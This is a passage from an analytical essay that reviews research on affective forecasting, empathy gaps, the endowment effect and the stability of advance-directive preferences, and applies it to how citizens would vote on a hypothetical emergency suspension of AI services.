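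The other main cause is focalism, concentrating on one event and ignoring everything else that will be happening. Levine and colleagues describe research in which American football fans overestimated how much their team's result would affect their happiness, largely because they overestimated how much they would think about it. Fans who first considered what else they would be doing in the following days made more moderate forecasts. Similarly, a voter imagining a 90-day suspension may think only of the missing services and overlook a family wedding or deadlines at work.

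Focalism can exaggerate forecasts of both pleasure and distress, but immune neglect should exaggerate only forecasts of distress, because people have no reason to talk themselves out of being happy. Across their first three studies, Gilbert and colleagues found a clear bias for bad events and almost none for good ones. They acknowledge that this difference may also have arisen because the bad events were more extreme than the good ones.

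### Did people misunderstand the question?

In most of these studies, researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time afterwards. They later ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues argue that many people misunderstand the first question. People who have just imagined losing an election, for example, think the researcher wants to know how they will feel about losing it. The woman in the earlier example would then answer 2. When she later reports an average mood of 6.5, the researcher records an error of 4.5 points, even though she correctly predicted how she would feel about the suspension.

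Levine and colleagues tested this with 394 students who preferred either Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 presidential election. Three weeks before the election, half of them predicted how happy they would be in general if Obama won, and half predicted how happy they would be about his winning. The two wordings produced nearly the same predictions. On a nine-point scale, Obama's supporters predicted 7.4 in general and 7.5 about the result, and McCain's supporters predicted 3.0 and 3.1. In the days after Obama won, students who reported their happiness in general had overestimated the effect of the election, McCain's supporters by 1.44 standard deviations. But when the question was about the result, McCain's supporters were as unhappy as predicted, and Obama's were slightly happier than predicted.

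In a separate study, Levine and colleagues asked students how they had understood the "in general" question about an election. Depending on how the options were worded, 75% or 81% said they thought it was about the result. Another group of students predicted their happiness after an exam. Those who got a lower grade than they expected had predicted 4.4 and later reported 6.4. The researchers had first asked some students how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, which made it clear that "in general" meant something else. These students predicted 5.4 and reported 6.0, so clearing up the misunderstanding removed about two thirds of the error.

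Levine and colleagues did a meta-analysis of 84 studies. People overestimated their feelings by an average of 0.80 standard deviations when researchers asked after a delay how they felt in general. The average was 0.37 for delayed questions about feelings toward the event, 0.16 for general questions asked immediately after the event, and practically zero for immediate questions about the event. Only the 0.80 average was reliably above zero.

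Gilbert and colleagues had answered a version of this objection in 1998. They argued that when people forget they will have other things on their minds, they are making a real mistake, called focalism, and the question is not at fault. In their laboratory experiments, they had also measured feelings only minutes after the event, when nobody could have forgotten it.

### The reply and the rejoinder

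Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who had both worked on the 1998 studies, replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). They accused Levine and colleagues of leaving out many studies that contradicted their claim, misclassifying studies, combining conditions designed to have opposite effects, and recording some results wrongly. They said that once these errors were corrected, the data did not support the claim that people predict the initial intensity of their feelings well.

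Part of the disagreement was over what counts as a delay. Levine and colleagues had counted any pause, even a few minutes or a few unrelated questions, so they put all six of the 1998 studies in the delayed category, including the one with the rejection letters. Wilson and Gilbert objected that people are obviously still thinking about an event two minutes later. Levine and colleagues had found no average overestimate for immediate questions about the event, but Wilson and Gilbert recalculated it and got 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.35 without the most disputed studies.

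Levine and colleagues responded with a new experiment in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013). One group read a summary of an article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the full article, averaging 4.9 on a nine-point scale. Other groups read the article and rated how they felt. Those who did so immediately averaged 4.3, those who first answered two questions about how well written and absorbing it was averaged 3.4, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.9.

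Levine and colleagues conclude from this that a short distraction is enough to create an impact bias, and that they were therefore right to count it as a delay. Their experiment supports that conclusion, but it also gives some support to Wilson and Gilbert. Even the immediate readers felt a little less bad than the forecasters had predicted, though the difference was not statistically significant. And if sadness fades by a third within two minutes, a person who expects it to last is wrong about its duration.

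Wilson and Gilbert also suggested that focalism might cause the misunderstanding, because people who expect an event to affect them strongly might assume that any question is about that event. In their rejoinder, Levine and colleagues checked this against their earlier data and found that students who thought the election more important were no more likely to misread the question. They also pointed out that the bias remained larger for general questions asked after a delay than for other questions, even with all the corrections Wilson and Gilbert wanted.

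### Accurate on average, or accurate for each person?

Researchers also disagree about what it means for a forecast to be accurate. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Mathieu and Gosling distinguished absolute from relative accuracy. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (Patel and Urry, 2024) explains that absolute accuracy is the difference between predicted and actual feelings, while relative accuracy is the correlation between them. If three people predict 2, 4 and 6 and then feel 4, 6 and 8, each is wrong by two points, but the correlation is perfect because the forecasts correctly show who will feel better than whom. Mathieu and Gosling found that people were inaccurate in the absolute sense and better in the relative one, but the average correlation across 16 studies was only 0.28, which leaves most of the differences between people unexplained.

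The distinction also weakens some of Levine and colleagues' evidence. In their election study, the correlation between predicted and actual feelings about Obama's victory was 0.89. That figure combines his supporters with McCain's, so students could contribute to it just by knowing which candidate they supported. In the exam study, students predicted their feelings about their grades almost exactly right on average, but the correlation was only 0.31. Levine and colleagues point out that "lower than expected" covered everything from a slight disappointment to a failed exam. Even so, an accurate average can hide many individual predictions that were too high or too low.

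Later studies have not settled the matter. Lench and colleagues (2019) found that people predicted the intensity of an emotion better than they predicted its frequency or their general mood, much as Levine and colleagues had argued. Christophe and Hansenne (2021), in *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, asked 295 people to predict how they would feel about a personal event four weeks away, such as a grandson's birthday or having to give relatives bad medical news. They telephoned participants within eight hours of the event and asked how they felt about it specifically, as Levine and colleagues recommend. They report that people underestimated their feelings, especially for negative events. But the scale ran from extremely bad to extremely good, so an underestimate means that people felt better than they had expected. For negative events, this is an impact bias that the wording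 of the question cannot explain.

Patel and Urry call the evidence mixed, since researchers have found that people sometimes overestimate, sometimes underestimate and sometimes accurately predict how intense their feelings will be. They suggest that the way researchers measure emotion may be one reason. In most of the recent studies they reviewed, researchers asked about particular emotions but averaged the ratings into a single score for positive or negative feeling. Nobody yet knows whether people predict fear, for instance, better or worse than they predict feeling bad in general.

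Both sides accept that people tend to overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood, though the usual method probably exaggerates the error. They still disagree about how well people predict the intensity of what they will feel while thinking about the event. This second kind of prediction matters more for the suspension clause, because a citizen who is deciding whether to demand an end to the suspension is thinking about it at that moment.

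### How the impact bias and the empathy gap fit together

Van Boven and colleagues think the impact bias and the empathy gap both come from people failing to foresee how actively they will respond to an emotional situation. People overestimate how bad they will feel because they do not foresee how well they will talk themselves out of distress. They underestimate how much their preferences will change because they do not foresee how strongly a drive such as thirst or fear will push them towards whatever relieves it. The two responses can work together. For example, someone facing an embarrassing performance can feel better by deciding that it is only a silly experiment, or by refusing to perform.

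The 1994 election is a useful test because the losing voters made both kinds of error. They expected their happiness to fall to 4.07, but it was 5.33. Before the election, they rated how good a governor Bush would be at 2.93 out of 7 and predicted that they would give him the same rating a month after a victory, but by then they gave him 3.60. He had not yet taken office, so they could not have been responding to his record as governor. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that the voters were making the best of a governor they were stuck with. If so, the same unforeseen coping made them less unhappy than they had predicted and improved their opinion of him.

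This fits Van Boven and colleagues' explanation but tests only half of it. The voters were probably calm by the time of the telephone call, and no fear or craving was driving them to change their minds about Bush. Their second error was therefore, strictly speaking, a failure to predict a change of attitude rather than a hot-cold empathy gap. A full test would have to measure predicted and actual feelings and choices in the same people while they were in a hot state.

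Van Boven and colleagues also use attention to explain when people will underestimate even their feelings. Everyday life usually distracts people from an event, so they feel less than they expected. When a situation keeps reminding them of the event, they can feel more than they expected. People who had recently been through a breakup, for example, underestimated how bad they would feel on Valentine's Day. People might also underestimate their feelings about a suspension that closed a local clinic and led the news every evening, because they would be reminded of it more often than of a lost election.

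Inferring choices from feelings, or feelings from choices, is therefore risky. In *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting*, Barkan (2024) asked students to plan whether they would accept a second gamble after winning or losing an identical first one, then had them decide again once they knew the result. They were more willing to gamble after a loss than they had planned, and less willing after a win. Barkan interprets this as an impact bias, meaning that the students overestimated how much winning or losing would affect them. But the task recorded choices, not feelings, so the students could also have underestimated how much a loss would change their appetite for risk, which is closer to an empathy gap.

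The same uncertainty applies to a citizen who feels less distressed by a suspension than she expected. She may have come to accept it, and if so she will probably support it more than she expected. Or she may feel better because she has found a way around it, and have no more sympathy for the law than before.

We also can't infer her vote from the fact that she exaggerated a forecast. In the earlier numerical example, a suspension would mean a loss of 10 units for her and carrying on an expected loss of 15, so she should approve the clause. If she imagines the suspension as a loss of 16, she will mistakenly reject the clause. If the expected loss from carrying on is really 8, but dread leads her to estimate it at 12, she will mistakenly approve the clause. If she exaggerates both of the original losses by half, she will compare 15 with 22.5 and correctly approve the clause.

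## Predicting one's own choices under fear, time pressure and loss

A citizen who exaggerates how bad a suspension would feel may still vote the right way, so evidence about feelings can't by itself show that people choose wrongly. A more direct test is to ask people what they would choose in an unpleasant situation and compare their answers with what people choose once they are in it. Psychologists have done this for fear and for the loss of possessions, but their main experiments offer only indirect evidence about decisions made in a hurry.

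### Fear of embarrassment

The best-known experiments use embarrassment, which researchers can produce safely and reliably. For *The illusion of courage in social predictions*, Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning (2005) played Rick James's "Super Freak" to 270 students in a lecture theatre and randomly gave each one a green or white sheet. The green sheets offered $5 to anyone willing to dance alone in front of the class for a minute. The white sheets described the same offer but stated that nobody with a white sheet would have to dance. All the students said whether they would do it for $5 and named the lowest payment they would accept.

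About a third (31%) of the students who only imagined the offer said they would dance, compared with 8% of those who really faced it. The lowest payment they would accept averaged $21 in the first group and $53 in the second, calculated on a logarithmic scale to limit the effect of a few very large demands. Students could refuse privately because the instructor was going to call on only some of the volunteers. In a companion study, 174 students considered miming an object or animal, such as a blender or a porcupine, for $5. About 31% of those who imagined it said yes, compared with 15% of those who might have to do it. Van Boven and colleagues call this error an illusion of courage.

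Facing the real offer did not make students much better at predicting one another's choices. Those with green sheets guessed that 31% of the others in their position would dance, although hardly any were willing to dance themselves. People tend to believe that others feel embarrassment less than they do, so a citizen who is too afraid to act may still expect others to act.

The dancing study also provided the evidence that embarrassment shifts attention from the fee to being judged. When Van Boven and colleagues looked at the two kinds of thought separately, only the drop in thoughts about the money was reliable. Anxiety seems to have reduced thoughts about the fee more than it increased thoughts about being judged.

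This study has two weaknesses as a test of prediction. It compared different people, and the students risked nothing by saying yes to an imaginary offer. *The Illusion of Courage in Self-Predictions* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2010) reports a small experiment that avoids both problems and comes close to a real advance choice. The experimenters offered students $2 to tell the class a funny story in five days' time, and told them that those who agreed would have to perform. Ten of 30 students agreed. When the experimenters asked again five days later, just before the performance, only four were still willing, and none of the students who had first refused now agreed.

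Another 31 students made the same choice just after watching a frightening 82-second clip from *The Shining*. Only two of them agreed to tell a story, and neither was willing to when the time came. The film had nothing to do with telling stories, so its effect suggests that the first group volunteered more readily because they were calm. The result doesn't show that frightened people predict accurately, because only two volunteered and so at most two could have overestimated their willingness. The results exclude a further 15 students who missed the second session, some of whom may have stayed away to avoid performing.

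A second experiment found the same pattern with 207 students and a less attractive offer, $2 for dancing to James Brown for three minutes. A third of those who imagined the offer said they would accept (17 of 52), but only 3% of those who faced it did (2 of 61). Of the students who watched a frightening or infuriating film before imagining the offer, 12% said they would accept. A short film therefore reduced the gap between predicted and actual acceptance by about 70%. The two films' effects did not differ reliably, but with about 45 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

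Exercise can also make people bolder when they predict their own choices. Van Boven and colleagues noted that aerobic exercise reduces anxiety and raises confidence, and they asked 48 gym users to imagine dancing for $5. Half of those who were about to exercise said they would dance, compared with 79% of those who had just finished. Nobody actually had to dance, so the study did not test these predictions, but the other experiments suggest that the people who had just exercised were probably less accurate.

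Van Boven and colleagues ran a follow-up with 82 students to check whether a frightening film makes people less willing to do anything at all. The clip reduced the share willing to dance from 28% to 12%, which just missed statistical significance, but made almost no difference to the share willing to transcribe interviews for the same fee (50% and 45%). Fear seems to have affected the embarrassing task in particular. The researchers did not measure how frightened or embarrassed the students were, because asking people about an emotion can weaken its influence. They also accept that other things contribute to the illusion of courage, such as wanting to think well of oneself or being more confident of one's skills when the test is far away.

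One well-known study, by Sherman in 1980, found the opposite error: people underestimated how willing they would be to sing "The Star-Spangled Banner" over the telephone. Van Boven and colleagues point out that singing to a stranger by telephone is less embarrassing than performing for one's classmates, and that Sherman's participants did it as a favour, without pay. Both explanations are reasonable, but they were proposed after the result was known. They also imply that the direction of the error depends on details that a voter or a legislator would find hard to judge in advance.

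Bold predictions can also change what people do. Four of the 30 students in the calm group went through with their stories, and nobody in the frightened group did. Having said yes may have helped those four perform. Citizens who voted for the suspension clause might similarly be steadier on the day than people who never committed themselves, even if less steady than they expected.

### Paying to avoid disgusting food

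In the dancing studies, calm people underestimated how much they would want to avoid something. Kang and Camerer (2013), in *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, tested for the same error with disgust. They showed 27 people pictures of 50 foods, such as pigs' feet, canned oysters and a large dollop of wasabi, and asked how much they would pay, from $0 to $4, to avoid eating each one. In the first round, the participants only imagined that they might have to eat the food. In the second, they knew that the computer would pick one of their bids and a random price. If the bid was at least as high as the price, the participant paid the price and ate nothing. Otherwise, they had to eat two or three spoonfuls.

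The average bid was $1.63 when the choice was hypothetical and $1.92 when it was real, about 18% more. People usually overstate what they would pay in hypothetical questions, probably because imaginary money is easy to spend, and that error alone would have made the hypothetical bids higher than the real ones. Kang and Camerer conclude that people underestimated their disgust by more than they underestimated the pain of paying.

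The imaginary round always came first, so the order could have contributed to the difference. Kang and Camerer chose this order because they thought real bids would affect later imaginary ones. They argue that seeing the same foods twice should have made the bids more alike. They also cite an earlier study of theirs on ordinary consumer goods, which found a gap in both orders. This second argument is weaker because the gap for ordinary goods runs in the opposite direction.

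The brain scans support the conclusion less clearly than the title suggests. Kang and Camerer expected stronger activity in the amygdala and the insula, regions associated with fear and disgust, when the choices were real. Activity in these regions varied with the bids more in real choices than in imaginary ones, but it was strongest for the least disgusting foods. They suggest that people bid little to avoid these foods and so expected to have to eat them. This is plausible, but they describe it as speculation.

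People are sometimes less willing to pay when the choice becomes real. Kang and Camerer cite work by FeldmanHall and colleagues in which people said they would give up more money to spare someone else mild electric shocks than they gave up when the shocks were real. Many supporters of the suspension clause may be in a similar position, because they too would be giving something up, in their case a service, to protect other people from a disaster that may never reach them. They could overestimate their generosity as well as their courage.

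### When people overestimate their fear

Clinical psychologists have found that people with phobias or panic disorder tend to predict more fear than they feel, which seems to contradict the illusion of courage. Stanley Rachman and his colleagues asked people afraid of snakes or enclosed spaces, and patients with panic disorder, to predict how afraid they would be in a situation they dreaded, then put them in it and asked how afraid they had been. *The Overprediction of Fear* reports that practice reduces this bias in anxiety patients but does not remove it. People who expect to be very frightened tend to avoid the situation, so they have fewer chances to find out that they were wrong.

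These are predictions of feeling, so they are compatible with the dancing studies, which concern behaviour. Telch, Ilai and colleagues (1994) recorded both in *Match-Mismatch of Fear, Panic and Performance*, which makes it a better comparison. They screened 2,650 psychology students and recruited 117 who had a marked fear of enclosed spaces. Each student looked into a dark corridor about 11 metres long and just over half a metre wide, then predicted how long they would stay inside and how high their fear would peak while they were there, on a scale from 0 to 100. The students then went in, not knowing that the experimenter would fetch anyone still inside after two minutes.

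| Prediction before the first visit | More than predicted | About as predicted | Less than predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest fear | 28% | 59% | 13% |
| Time spent inside | 46% | 48% | 6% |

The result for fear is the opposite of Rachman's. More than twice as many students underpredicted their fear as overpredicted it, although most were within ten points. This may be partly because so many of them stayed longer than they had planned, which gave them more time to become afraid. Students who had been more afraid than they expected on the first visit raised their predictions for the second, and those who had been less afraid lowered theirs. Their fear on the second visit did not depend on how wrong the first prediction had been.

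Nearly half of the students stayed in the corridor longer than they had predicted, so the result for behaviour is the opposite of that in the dancing studies. One explanation is that they were already afraid when they made the prediction, because they had a long-standing fear, had just looked into the corridor and were about to go in. The students in the lecture theatre who imagined dancing had nothing to be nervous about. Frightened people may expect too little of themselves, just as calm people expect too much. Another explanation is that some students may have stayed to please the experimenter, who had told them to stay as long as they could.

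The clinical findings therefore limit the claim that people underestimate fear's influence, which applies best to people who are calm when they predict and not especially anxious about the subject. Citizens who already dread advanced AI systems might expect to panic on the day of a confirmed event and then manage fairly well, while those who have never worried about them might be surprised by how strongly they react. Simply Psychology's *Overestimating Fear Doesn't Predict Exposure Therapy Success for Panic Disorder* describes a study suggesting that patients can recover without becoming better at predicting their fear, so coping with fear and predicting it may be separate skills.

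### Is embarrassment a good substitute for fear of a catastrophe?

Ethics committees would not let researchers convince people that a disaster was under way to test their predictions, so researchers need a substitute. Embarrassment has the advantage that almost everyone has experienced it many times and can feel a little of it just by imagining a performance. If people mispredict their choices even when the state is this familiar, they have less reason to trust their predictions about a state they have never been in. Van Boven and colleagues call embarrassment a conservative test for this reason.

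But the two situations differ in what fear makes people want. A student who is afraid of dancing can end the fear by saying no, at a cost of $5. A citizen who is afraid after a dangerous event has no such simple way to end her fear. She may demand the suspension because she thinks it will make her safer, or demand its end because the clinic has closed. The dancing studies suggest that she will want relief from her fear more strongly than she expected, but they don't show which policy she will think would bring it. They also concern a few minutes of discomfort, while a suspension lasts 90 days.

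Disgust is an even more limited substitute, because it attaches to a particular object and a disgusted person wants only to avoid that object. Kang and Camerer say that their results apply most directly to decisions about avoiding bodily unpleasantness such as pain, and that whether they extend to less visceral choices, like buying an extended warranty, has yet to be tested. Voting on emergency law is no more visceral than buying a warranty.

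Embarrassment may be more relevant to officials than to voters, and officials would face embarrassment itself rather than another emotion it stands in for. Van Boven and colleagues cite research that connects fear of embarrassment with failing to help in an emergency, speak against unpopular policies or disobey authority. They also retell a story about a waitress who began to choke at a party and, out of embarrassment, ran to the women's toilets, where she might have died alone. A member of the body that has to confirm the dangerous event may be sure, in a calm year, that she would raise the alarm on good evidence. With cameras waiting and a chance of being wrong in public, she may find it much harder than she expected.

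### Time pressure

Whether a deadline changes people's choices and whether people can foresee the change are separate questions. Suppose that 40% of citizens would vote to lift the suspension if they had a week to think about it, and 60% if they had ten minutes. A researcher could discover this difference by giving one group a week and another ten minutes, but the result would not show whether people can predict it. If citizens in the calm year had forecast that 60% would vote to lift it under a ten-minute deadline, they would have been right, whereas a forecast of 45% would have missed three quarters of the change.

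To measure how well people predict their own choices under time pressure, an experiment must collect their predictions and then impose the deadline. None of the standard experiments on empathy gaps does this. *Changing Places*, the 2013 review by Van Boven and colleagues, has sections on bodily drives, social anxiety, ownership and overexposure, but none on time pressure. A study that only compares hurried with unhurried choosers can show how their choices differ, but not whether people predict that difference correctly.

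The nearest evidence is the funny-story experiment, in which the number of willing students fell from ten to four as the performance came closer. That experiment varied how soon the event would happen, not how long students had to decide. Emergencies usually combine an imminent event with a short deadline, but the two may affect choices differently. An imminent event arouses emotion. A short deadline also leaves even calm people less time to check facts, ask for advice or work out consequences. A legislator with ten minutes to vote on lifting the suspension might choose badly only because she has not read the investigators' report.

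A better test would not be hard to design. Researchers could ask people, with no time limit, to predict what they would choose in a described emergency if they had ten minutes to decide, and pay them for accurate predictions. Some weeks later, a random half would face the scenario with ten minutes to decide and the rest with a day. The second group is necessary because people may change their minds over several weeks for reasons unrelated to hurry. Comparing the two groups' choices would measure the effect of the deadline, and comparing the hurried group's predictions with its choices would measure the forecasting error.

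It is reasonable to suspect that people mispredict their hurried choices, but until there is evidence of this kind, the direction of the error is unknown. Someone short of time might stick to a decision already made, which would favour leaving the suspension in place, or might choose whatever ends the disruption fastest.

### Losing what one owns

A suspension takes away something people already have, and people usually demand more to give up an object than they would pay, or forgo, to get it. Economists call this the endowment effect and often explain it by loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. In *A Bias in the Prediction of Tastes*, Loewenstein and Adler (1995) tested whether people anticipate the endowment effect.

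In one experiment, students in several classes were shown a university mug. About half of them were asked to imagine owning it and to say, for amounts from 25 cents to $10, whether they would keep the mug or trade it for the money. A few minutes later, everyone received a mug and made the same choices for real. At Carnegie Mellon University, the students who made predictions expected to part with the mug for $3.73 on average, but then asked for $5.40. At the University of Pittsburgh, the figures were $3.27 and $4.56. Students who had made no prediction asked for even more ($6.46 at Carnegie Mellon and $4.98 at Pittsburgh), so those who had predicted may have kept their prices down to stay close to their predictions.

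The predictions in that experiment had no consequences for the participants. In a second experiment, with 106 executive students at Northwestern University, Loewenstein and Adler told one group that a coin toss would decide whether they got a mug, and that the selling price they named beforehand would be binding if they won. Their average price was $4.16. Students who already had a mug asked for $5.96, and students without one valued it at $4.05 when choosing between a mug and money. After the toss, the 34 winners said what price they would set if they could choose again. Seventeen wanted to raise it, 14 would have kept it the same and three wanted to lower it.

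These figures give a value for α, which in the projection bias model is the share of a coming change that people fail to foresee. Owning the mug raised its value by $1.91, from $4.05 to $5.96. The students foresaw only 11 cents of that increase, so α is 1.80/1.91, or 0.94. This is far higher than the 0.31 and 0.42 from the snack experiment. The groups were small, and the margin of error is roughly ±0.45, but even the low end of that range is about 0.5.

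*Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers* (Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein, 2000) reports two studies with 104 Cornell students. Some received a mug and named their lowest selling price, while others named the most they would pay for one. Each side then guessed the other's average. Across both studies, buyers guessed that owners would ask for $4.18, but owners asked for $5.78. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $3.30, but buyers offered $1.69. Each side's guess was off by about $1.60, or 39% of the difference between the actual selling and buying prices.

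Neither money nor education helped much. In the second study, some students could earn $2 by guessing within 50 cents of the true average, but their guesses were not reliably better. In the first study, about half of the students had been to a lecture that explained the endowment effect with a very similar mug experiment, yet their errors were as large as everyone else's. Van Boven and colleagues did not check how much these students remembered of the lecture, so the result is weaker evidence against education than it seems.

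If attachment is emotional, people should predict it less accurately for objects they have feelings about. *Changing Places* reports a test of this with 76 students. Each student either owned or could buy a chocolate bar or a highlighter pen. Buyers predicted what price they would ask if they owned the object, and owners predicted what they would pay for it if they did not.

| Object | Owners' selling price | What buyers thought they would ask as owners | Buyers' price | What owners thought they would pay as buyers |
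|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate bar | $2.52 | $1.13 | $1.06 | $1.70 |
| Highlighter | $1.66 | $1.14 | $0.97 | $1.21 |

The errors in cents were larger for chocolate than for highlighters, as Van Boven and colleagues expected, partly because ownership changed the price of chocolate more. Buyers missed 95% of the change for chocolate and 75% for highlighters, while owners missed 44% and 35%, so the difference between the objects is smaller than it looks in cents. Calm buyers were worse than owners at imagining the other role, which fits the idea that cold-to-hot predictions are harder, but each group had only about 19 students.

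The link to loss aversion is less certain for two reasons. First, the endowment effect has several causes, so buyers who misjudge an owner's price may be overlooking something other than the pain of losing the object. Second, people also misjudge others in their own position. PsyPost reports a study by Didem Kurt and Jeffrey Inman in which mug owners underestimated what other owners would ask, and buyers overestimated what other buyers would pay by more than 20%. An empathy gap cannot explain these mistakes, because the participants were in the same state as the people they were judging. This second problem matters less for Loewenstein and Adler's results, because their participants predicted their own prices.

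In the earlier numerical example, the voter was wrong about her future preference only if α was above 0.5. The estimates for ownership fall on both sides of 0.5, so it is unclear whether she would be wrong. But they suggest that losing a possession is at least as hard to imagine as hunger.

Current users of AI systems, unlike the students without mugs, already have what the suspension would take away, but they may be no better at predicting how they would react to losing it. Loewenstein and Adler describe an unpublished experiment by Kahneman and Loewenstein in which people who had been given an object did not rank it any higher than before against other objects. Their attachment appeared only when they had to consider exchanging it. People may have to face a loss before they notice how attached they are, which would also explain why they learn so little about their attachment from a lifetime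 of owning things. A man who uses an AI system every day in the calm year may therefore think he could easily do without it until he hears the announcement.

### Why a loss may hurt less than people expect

Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues (2006), in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, seem to have found the reverse. In two studies, people predicted that losing money in a gambling task would affect their feelings more than winning the same amount. When they gambled, losing affected them less than they had predicted. They had overestimated how much they would dwell on a loss and underestimated how readily they would explain it away. Kermer and colleagues conclude that losses outweigh gains mainly in people's forecasts and much less in their experience.

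People underestimate how strongly they will resist a loss but overestimate how much it will hurt. These findings can both be true because the mug studies record the price someone demands while she still has the mug, whereas Kermer and colleagues recorded how people felt after the money had gone. An owner may even refuse a good offer because she exaggerates how much she would miss the mug, a reluctance she did not foresee before she owned it.

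The voter in the numerical example could make both errors. In the calm year she expects the suspension to feel like a loss of 12, but on the day of the announcement the prospect of it feels like 20 and she wants it lifted. If it goes ahead anyway, she finds other ways of doing things, and by the fourth week it feels like 8. On polling day she underestimated how strongly she would resist the suspension, and on the day of the announcement she overestimated how bad it would be.

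Some independent evidence suggests that people's choices about losses do not always match their feelings about them. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) report that people's happiness after gains and losses is unrelated to how averse to losses they are when choosing. If people refused gambles because losing made them miserable, those most averse to losses should also feel worst when they lost. According to *Models of affective decision-making*, researchers have paid more attention to how outcomes affect feelings than to how feelings about possible outcomes shape choices, so the mechanism is still uncertain.

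Fear may not increase loss aversion, or the reverse. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge note that people with generalised anxiety disorder are more averse to risk than others but no more averse to losses. They also cite a study that linked high levels of the stress hormone cortisol to less loss aversion, along with work that casts doubt on this link. A frightening event would therefore not necessarily make people more reluctant to give up the services they are about to lose.

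Kermer and colleagues' result is also less reassuring about large losses, because the losses in it were only a few dollars, which people can tell themselves didn't matter. A missed course of treatment or a failed business is harder to explain away, and someone facing one may be right to expect it to hurt. The voter's fall from 20 to 8 is therefore more believable for a person who loses a convenient assistant than for one whose mother's clinic has closed.

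The evidence for each state looks like this:

| State | Direction of error | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of embarrassment | Calm people overestimate their willingness to perform | Fairly good: several experiments with real choices, but student samples, small stakes and one contrary result |
| Disgust | People underestimate what they will pay to avoid it | Limited: 27 people, with the imaginary choices always first |
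| Fear in phobic or anxious people | Mixed for feelings; in one study, many were braver than they predicted | Moderate for feelings, limited for behaviour; most were probably already afraid when predicting |
| Fear of a catastrophe | Unknown | Indirect: inferred from milder emotions |
| Time pressure | Unknown | Very weak: the nearest experiment varied how soon the event would happen and set no deadline |
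| Loss of a possession (choices) | People underestimate how much they will demand to give it up | Good for small objects: several experiments, some with money at stake, but small groups and more than one possible cause |
| Loss of money (feelings) | People overestimate how much it will hurt | Moderate: two gambling studies with small losses |

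## Medical advance directives as a test of calm choices

Studies of medical advance directives probably provide the best record of how well calm choices hold up. Patients say in advance whether they would want doctors to restart their heart, feed them through a tube or put them on a ventilator, and researchers can ask the same patients again after an illness. The stakes can be life and death and the delay is often years, whereas most experiments on fear and loss use students, small sums of money and delays of minutes or days.

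The evidence is weakest for patients who can no longer make decisions, which is when a directive takes effect, because nobody can find out whether they still agree with it. Researchers must rely on patients who can still answer, and often ask them about an imagined illness worse than their own. Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, analysed 39 original studies of how and why these preferences change. Only eight compared preferences before and after a particular event, and few recruited enough people over 80.

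### Pain relief in labour

Childbirth avoids this problem, because a woman in labour can still say what she wants. Christensen-Szalanski (1984), in *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, asked women about pain and anaesthesia before, during and after labour. Around a month before the birth and in early labour, they mostly preferred to avoid anaesthesia. In active labour, their preferences shifted towards avoiding pain. A month after the birth, they again preferred to avoid anaesthesia for their next child.

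Christensen-Szalanski attributed the reversal to present bias. Loewenstein objected that if closeness in time were the cause, some women should have changed their minds in the last weeks of pregnancy, but the reversals came after labour had begun. Women who had previously given birth also changed their minds. This suggests that the pain itself caused the reversals, and that having felt it before did not help women much in predicting its effect.

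The return to the original preference is harder to interpret. In the ice-water experiments, people who were free of pain underestimated how much it had influenced them, so the mothers may have forgotten what labour was like. Or they may have remembered it well and decided they could bear it again.

Later research supports the finding that women change their minds during labour, but doesn't settle which preference was better. *Survey of the Factors Associated with a Woman's Choice*, from a hospital in Stanford, California, reports that many women arrived with little desire for an epidural but wanted one once labour was under way. The researchers collected these answers after delivery, so memory may have distorted them. They also acknowledge that staff may have offered epidurals as the standard way to get through the difficult part of labour, so pain may not have been the only influence.

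In *Maternal Satisfaction and Pain Control in Women Electing Natural Childbirth*, Kannan, Jamison and Datta (2001) compared 23 women who planned and had a natural birth with 24 who planned one but asked for an epidural during labour. The epidural group reported much less pain, but 88% of them were less satisfied with the birth than the women who had gone without.

The women chose their own groups, so this result may not support the calm preference. Those who asked for an epidural had longer labours and more pain than they had expected, and might have been even less satisfied without one. Some also felt that asking for it was a failure. They could feel this only because they had planned to do without one, so the advance choice itself may have caused part of their disappointment.

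### The dip after a stay in hospital

Researchers on an American project called ADVANCE followed 401 people over 65 through three annual interviews. At each one, participants said whether they would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in each of four serious illnesses. During the study, 88 of them spent more than 48 hours in hospital, and the researchers gave these people an extra interview about two weeks after they went home.

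In the extra interview, participants wanted less treatment than they had before going into hospital. The drop was larger for resuscitation and for artificial feeding and hydration than for less invasive treatments. By the next annual interview, several months later, their preferences had almost returned to their original level.

The earlier test of asking people again once they are calm suggests that the dip is the effect of a passing state. Two calm answers would agree even if both were wrong, so the agreement between the annual answers doesn't show that they are the ones to trust. Someone who cannot imagine in one January how exhausting a serious illness is will probably be no better at imagining it the next January.

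The answers participants gave after leaving hospital may deserve more weight because their memory of treatment was fresh and because doctors follow directives when patients are very ill. But the participants were still recovering, and the illnesses they were asked about were still imagined. They may have expected to feel as worn out in future as they did that week, which would be a hot-to-cold error.

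The dip therefore doesn't show which answer was mistaken, but it does make the date on a directive important. A woman who signs a directive two weeks after leaving hospital may refuse resuscitation that she would have accepted a month before her illness and would accept again six months later. A doctor who knows when she signed has a reason to ask her again. A directive she signed in good health deserves the same caution, because she may have requested treatment that she would not want while ill.

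### Why two reviews reached different conclusions

Auriemma, Nguyen and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of end-of-life preferences*, found that more than 70% of preferences stayed the same in 17 of the 24 studies with enough data to calculate this. People who were seriously ill or in hospital had more stable preferences than older people without a serious illness, and refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it.

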